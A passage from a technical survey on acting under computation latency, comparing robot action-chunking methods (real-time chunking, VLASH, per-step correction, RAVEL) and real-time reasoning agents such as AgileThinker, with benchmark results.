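The simplest way to avoid pauses is *naive overlap*. The robot carries out the old chunk while the policy computes, then switches to the new chunk and skips the actions whose time has passed. However, the two chunks may not fit together. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives an example in which the old chunk goes above an obstacle and the new one, based on a later image, goes below it. Switching halfway makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two plans could steer it towards the obstacle.

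Their method, *real-time chunking*, makes the new chunk continue the old one. Their policies start from random numbers and refine all the actions of a chunk together in a few steps. Suppose a chunk has 16 actions and will be ready after 4 control periods. The robot will carry out the next 4 actions of the old chunk while it waits, so the method pulls the first 4 actions of the new chunk strongly towards them at every refinement step. It pulls the next 7 less and less strongly, so they can respond more freely to the new image, and it doesn't pull the last 5 at all. With this method, a two-armed robot could light a match despite a latency of over 300 ms, and it performed the same motion 20% faster than with pauses.

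Real-time chunking works with existing policies, but the pulling requires extra computation, which delays the new chunk. Tang and colleagues measured an increase in latency from 23.2 to 48.4 ms on an H100, a data-centre processor.

In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) move this work into training. For each training example, they choose a random delay, give the policy that many recorded actions as already settled, and train it to produce only the rest. Average latency was 108 ms, compared with 135 ms for real-time chunking. When a real robot built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the two methods performed about equally well, and both were faster than stopping to compute. In simulation, the new method did better at delays of two or more steps and very slightly worse at shorter ones.

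The designer has to choose the range of delays before training. Because successive actions are usually similar, the policy may also learn to copy the settled actions and respond less to the camera. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* reduces this risk by using the settled actions as input only for the actions that come soon after them.

VLASH, the method of Tang and colleagues, gives the policy the position the robot will have reached when the new actions begin. If the arm is at 10 cm and its remaining commands will move it 1 cm in each of the next 4 control periods, the policy receives the position 14 cm together with the current image. The robot can predict its own position because those commands are already fixed, but it can't predict the rest of the scene this way, so the image is still out of date. Existing policies made too little use of the position, so in training Tang and colleagues paired each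 image with several later positions and the movements that followed.

They tested four methods on a real robot, which moved at twice its normal speed:

| Method | Ping-pong balls returned | Whack-a-mole hits per round |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping to compute | 0 of 20 | 3.2 |
| Naive overlap | 0 of 20 | 8.6 |
| Real-time chunking | 0 of 20 | 11.0 |
| VLASH | 11 of 20 | 28.8 |

Tang and colleagues also report that VLASH cuts the worst-case reaction time on the H100 from 546 to 46 ms. By their formula, naive overlap would cut it just as much, since its latency is the same. But naive overlap didn't return a single ball, so a quick reaction wasn't enough in this task; the new actions also had to start from where the arm was.

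All these methods still leave the robot committed to part of a chunk. *Leave No Observation Behind* proposes a small extra network that runs at every control step. It takes the newest observation and the action the large policy planned for that moment, and outputs a correction. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) also uses fresh observations within a chunk, but intervenes only when the movement drifts off course.

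### The comparison of May 2026

Agouzoul tested naive overlap and four of these methods with the same base policies and data. On LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, the policy produced chunks of 50 actions. The success rates are approximate:

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Naive overlap | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training with simulated delays of up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
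| VLASH, trained for delays of up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| Correction at every step | 70% | 58% |

Real-time chunking was best without delay, and correction at every step was best at delays of 4 steps or more. The figures for VLASH are too favourable because recorded demonstrations supplied the policy with the robot's true future position, which a real robot wouldn't have. Each figure rests on 400 attempts, so the two-point difference between the last two methods at the longest delay could be due to chance.

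The ranking differed on Kinetix, a set of fast two-dimensional physics tasks. With 16-action chunks and a delay of 8 steps, correction at every step still solved over 90% of the tasks, while naive overlap solved fewer than 40%. Training with simulated delay performed well on Kinetix, even at delays longer than in training, whereas its success rate on LIBERO fell by more than half. VLASH did worse at short delays when it was trained for long ones. Agouzoul kept the delay constant within each test, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods perform when the delay varies.

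Correction at every step performs well because the small network is fast enough for the control loop. At 50 actions a second, each control period lasts 20 ms. On an RTX 3090, the large policy took 405 ms, or about 20 periods, while each correction took 7.3 ms and so fit within one. Correcting all 50 actions in a chunk increased the chunk's total computation by 75%.

Acting while computing also makes scheduling harder, because the program has to track how much of each plan the robot has carried out. Chen combined this overlap with an existing method for speeding up a robot's movements, and successes in 50 attempts fell from 45 to 20. The sped-up commands moved the arm less far than the program assumed, and the error accumulated from one plan to the next. Correcting the commands raised successes to 47.

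### Pairing a fast system with a slow one

*RAVEL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides a single robot policy into a slow part and a fast part, similar to pairing a large policy with a small correction network. The slow part interprets the images and the written instruction. The fast part keeps a queue of unfinished future actions and refines the whole queue once per control step. After each refinement, the first action is ready to carry out, and a new unfinished one joins the end. The fast part uses the latest available interpretation and also receives that interpretation's age as an input. A small image network can supply the current view.

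On an RTX 4090, this reduced the time from an observation to the first action from 273 to 93 ms for π0.5, a successor of π0. In 1,800 simulated attempts to grasp and place moving objects, it succeeded 46.9% of the time with the small image network and 44.1% without it. The overlap method published with the benchmark reached 35.5%. Most of the gain over that method therefore came without the current view, which added another 2.8 percentage points.

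#### The Real-Time Reasoning Gym

Language models can also work in pairs. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which has three games. In Freeway the player crosses a road, in Snake the food disappears after a while, and in Overcooked the player shares a kitchen with a partner. The game advances one step each time a fixed number of tokens has been generated, set between 4,000 and 32,000. If the agent has no action ready, it keeps moving in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stands idle.

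Wen and colleagues compared three agents. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek V3, a language model that answers without long reasoning, and chooses an action at every step. The planning agent uses DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length and writes a plan for several steps. The third agent, AgileThinker, runs both models in parallel. R1 reasons about the game state as it was when R1 started reasoning. Towards the end of each step, V3 reads R1's unfinished reasoning and the latest state, then chooses an action.

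At 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. At medium difficulty, cutting the time per step from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens lowered the planning agent's score from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58.

The slow model's advice is always somewhat out of date. In one game of Snake, the planning agent hit a wall because the snake had moved while the model was reasoning. AgileThinker avoids some of these errors because V3 can check the advice against the current state. Advice about a distant goal also stays useful longer than advice about the next move. R1's reasoning concerns the game in progress, unlike the instructions that a slow teacher writes between games.

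Wen and colleagues also ran R1 alone and cut off its reasoning at the time limit. It scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3, because a cut-off answer usually contained no action. A reasoning model is therefore not an anytime algorithm unless it is designed to give a usable answer whenever it is stopped.

A test with a real clock gave the same ranking:

| Agent | Overcooked | Freeway | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|
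| AgileThinker | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Reactive agent | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Planning agent | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

In this test the game advanced once every six minutes. At the speed Wen and colleagues measured, even the fast model needs around a minute and a half to generate about 2,000 tokens, its best limit in Snake. The results support pairing a fast model with a slow one, but these two models are far too slow for a robot. AgileThinker also uses more computation than either model alone, and it needs access to the slow model's reasoning, which several leading companies don't provide.

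### Training under a running clock

A single language model can also learn when to stop reasoning. Each reasoning token gives it another round of serial steps, but in a real-time game, play continues while it writes. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (November 2026), Schneider, Schneider and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by trial and error on real-time versions of Frogger and Snake.

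Their method has three parts. The game advances after every Δ tokens, whether or not the model has chosen an action. Each new state of the game enters the model's input while it is still reasoning, so it can change its mind. And training starts with a slow game, at 1,600 tokens per step, then speeds it up after every 40 of the 640 training steps. If the final pace is 50 tokens per step, each change multiplies Δ by

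(50/1,600)^(40/640) ≈ 0.805,

a reduction of about 19%.

Schneider and colleagues added the parts one at a time in Snake. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Training method | Familiar tasks, Δ = 200 | Familiar tasks, Δ = 50 | New task, Δ = 200 | New task, Δ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Game keeps running | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| New states arrive during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
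| Game speeds up gradually | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The running clock made the largest difference. Receiving new states helped most in the slower game, where the model had time to use them, and the gradual speed-up helped more in faster games.

Models were also tested on a new Frogger task, a return trip across the road. At 50 tokens per step, the model trained on a game that waited for its actions lost every time because the game moved on before it acted. A model trained with a fixed limit of Δ tokens per action always acted in time but won only 24.2% of games, losing the rest through bad moves. The model trained with the full method won 69.3%, losing 19.0% by acting too late and 11.7% through bad moves. At 400 tokens per step, the fixed-limit model did slightly better than the full method, winning 97.2% of games compared with 94.6%.

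Schneider and colleagues report an average advantage of 33% on familiar tasks and 55% on new ones over the best method that didn't train under time limits. The fixed limit is a fairer comparison. On new tasks, the full method earned 83% of the possible reward on average, compared with 61% for the fixed limit and 18% for AgileThinker. The AgileThinker result doesn't settle which design is better, because Schneider and colleagues built AgileThinker from a small model trained on a waiting game and gave it at most 400 tokens per step, a tenth of the lowest limit in Wen and colleagues' tests.

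On the processor from the earlier examples, a model of this size would need about 4 ms per token, so 50 tokens would take 0.2 seconds. That is much closer to the speed a robot needs than six minutes, but it is still ten of the arm's control periods. The experiments measured time only in tokens, and the games had simple boards and a few possible moves. The gradual speed-up also requires control over how fast the world runs, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real street.

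### What acts in the meantime

Any agent that computes for longer than a control period needs a faster way to choose actions until the result is ready. Running staggered copies of the slow policy produces results more often, but the agent still has to act before the first one is ready.

With action chunks, the fast function is a list of stored actions, which takes almost no time to read but can run out. A chunk has to cover the time between images plus the latency. If the policy starts on a new image every 25 actions and the latency is 4 control periods, each chunk must contain at least 29 actions, so a chunk of 30 is enough. If a slow connection raises the latency to 13 control periods, a chunk must contain 38 actions, and a chunk of 30 leaves the robot with no actions for the last 8 periods, or 160 ms. Chen's program then holds the arm in position. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2.2 metres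 in that time and has no equally safe way to wait.

A faster function is useful only if it has enough time to choose well. When Wen and colleagues limited AgileThinker's fast model to 500 tokens, it scored poorly because that was too few to read the advice and work out an action. Schneider and colleagues' model has no fast partner, so its frog stays in traffic whenever the model reasons for too long. A simple rule that moves the frog away from an approaching car might prevent some of those losses, but Schneider and colleagues didn't test one.
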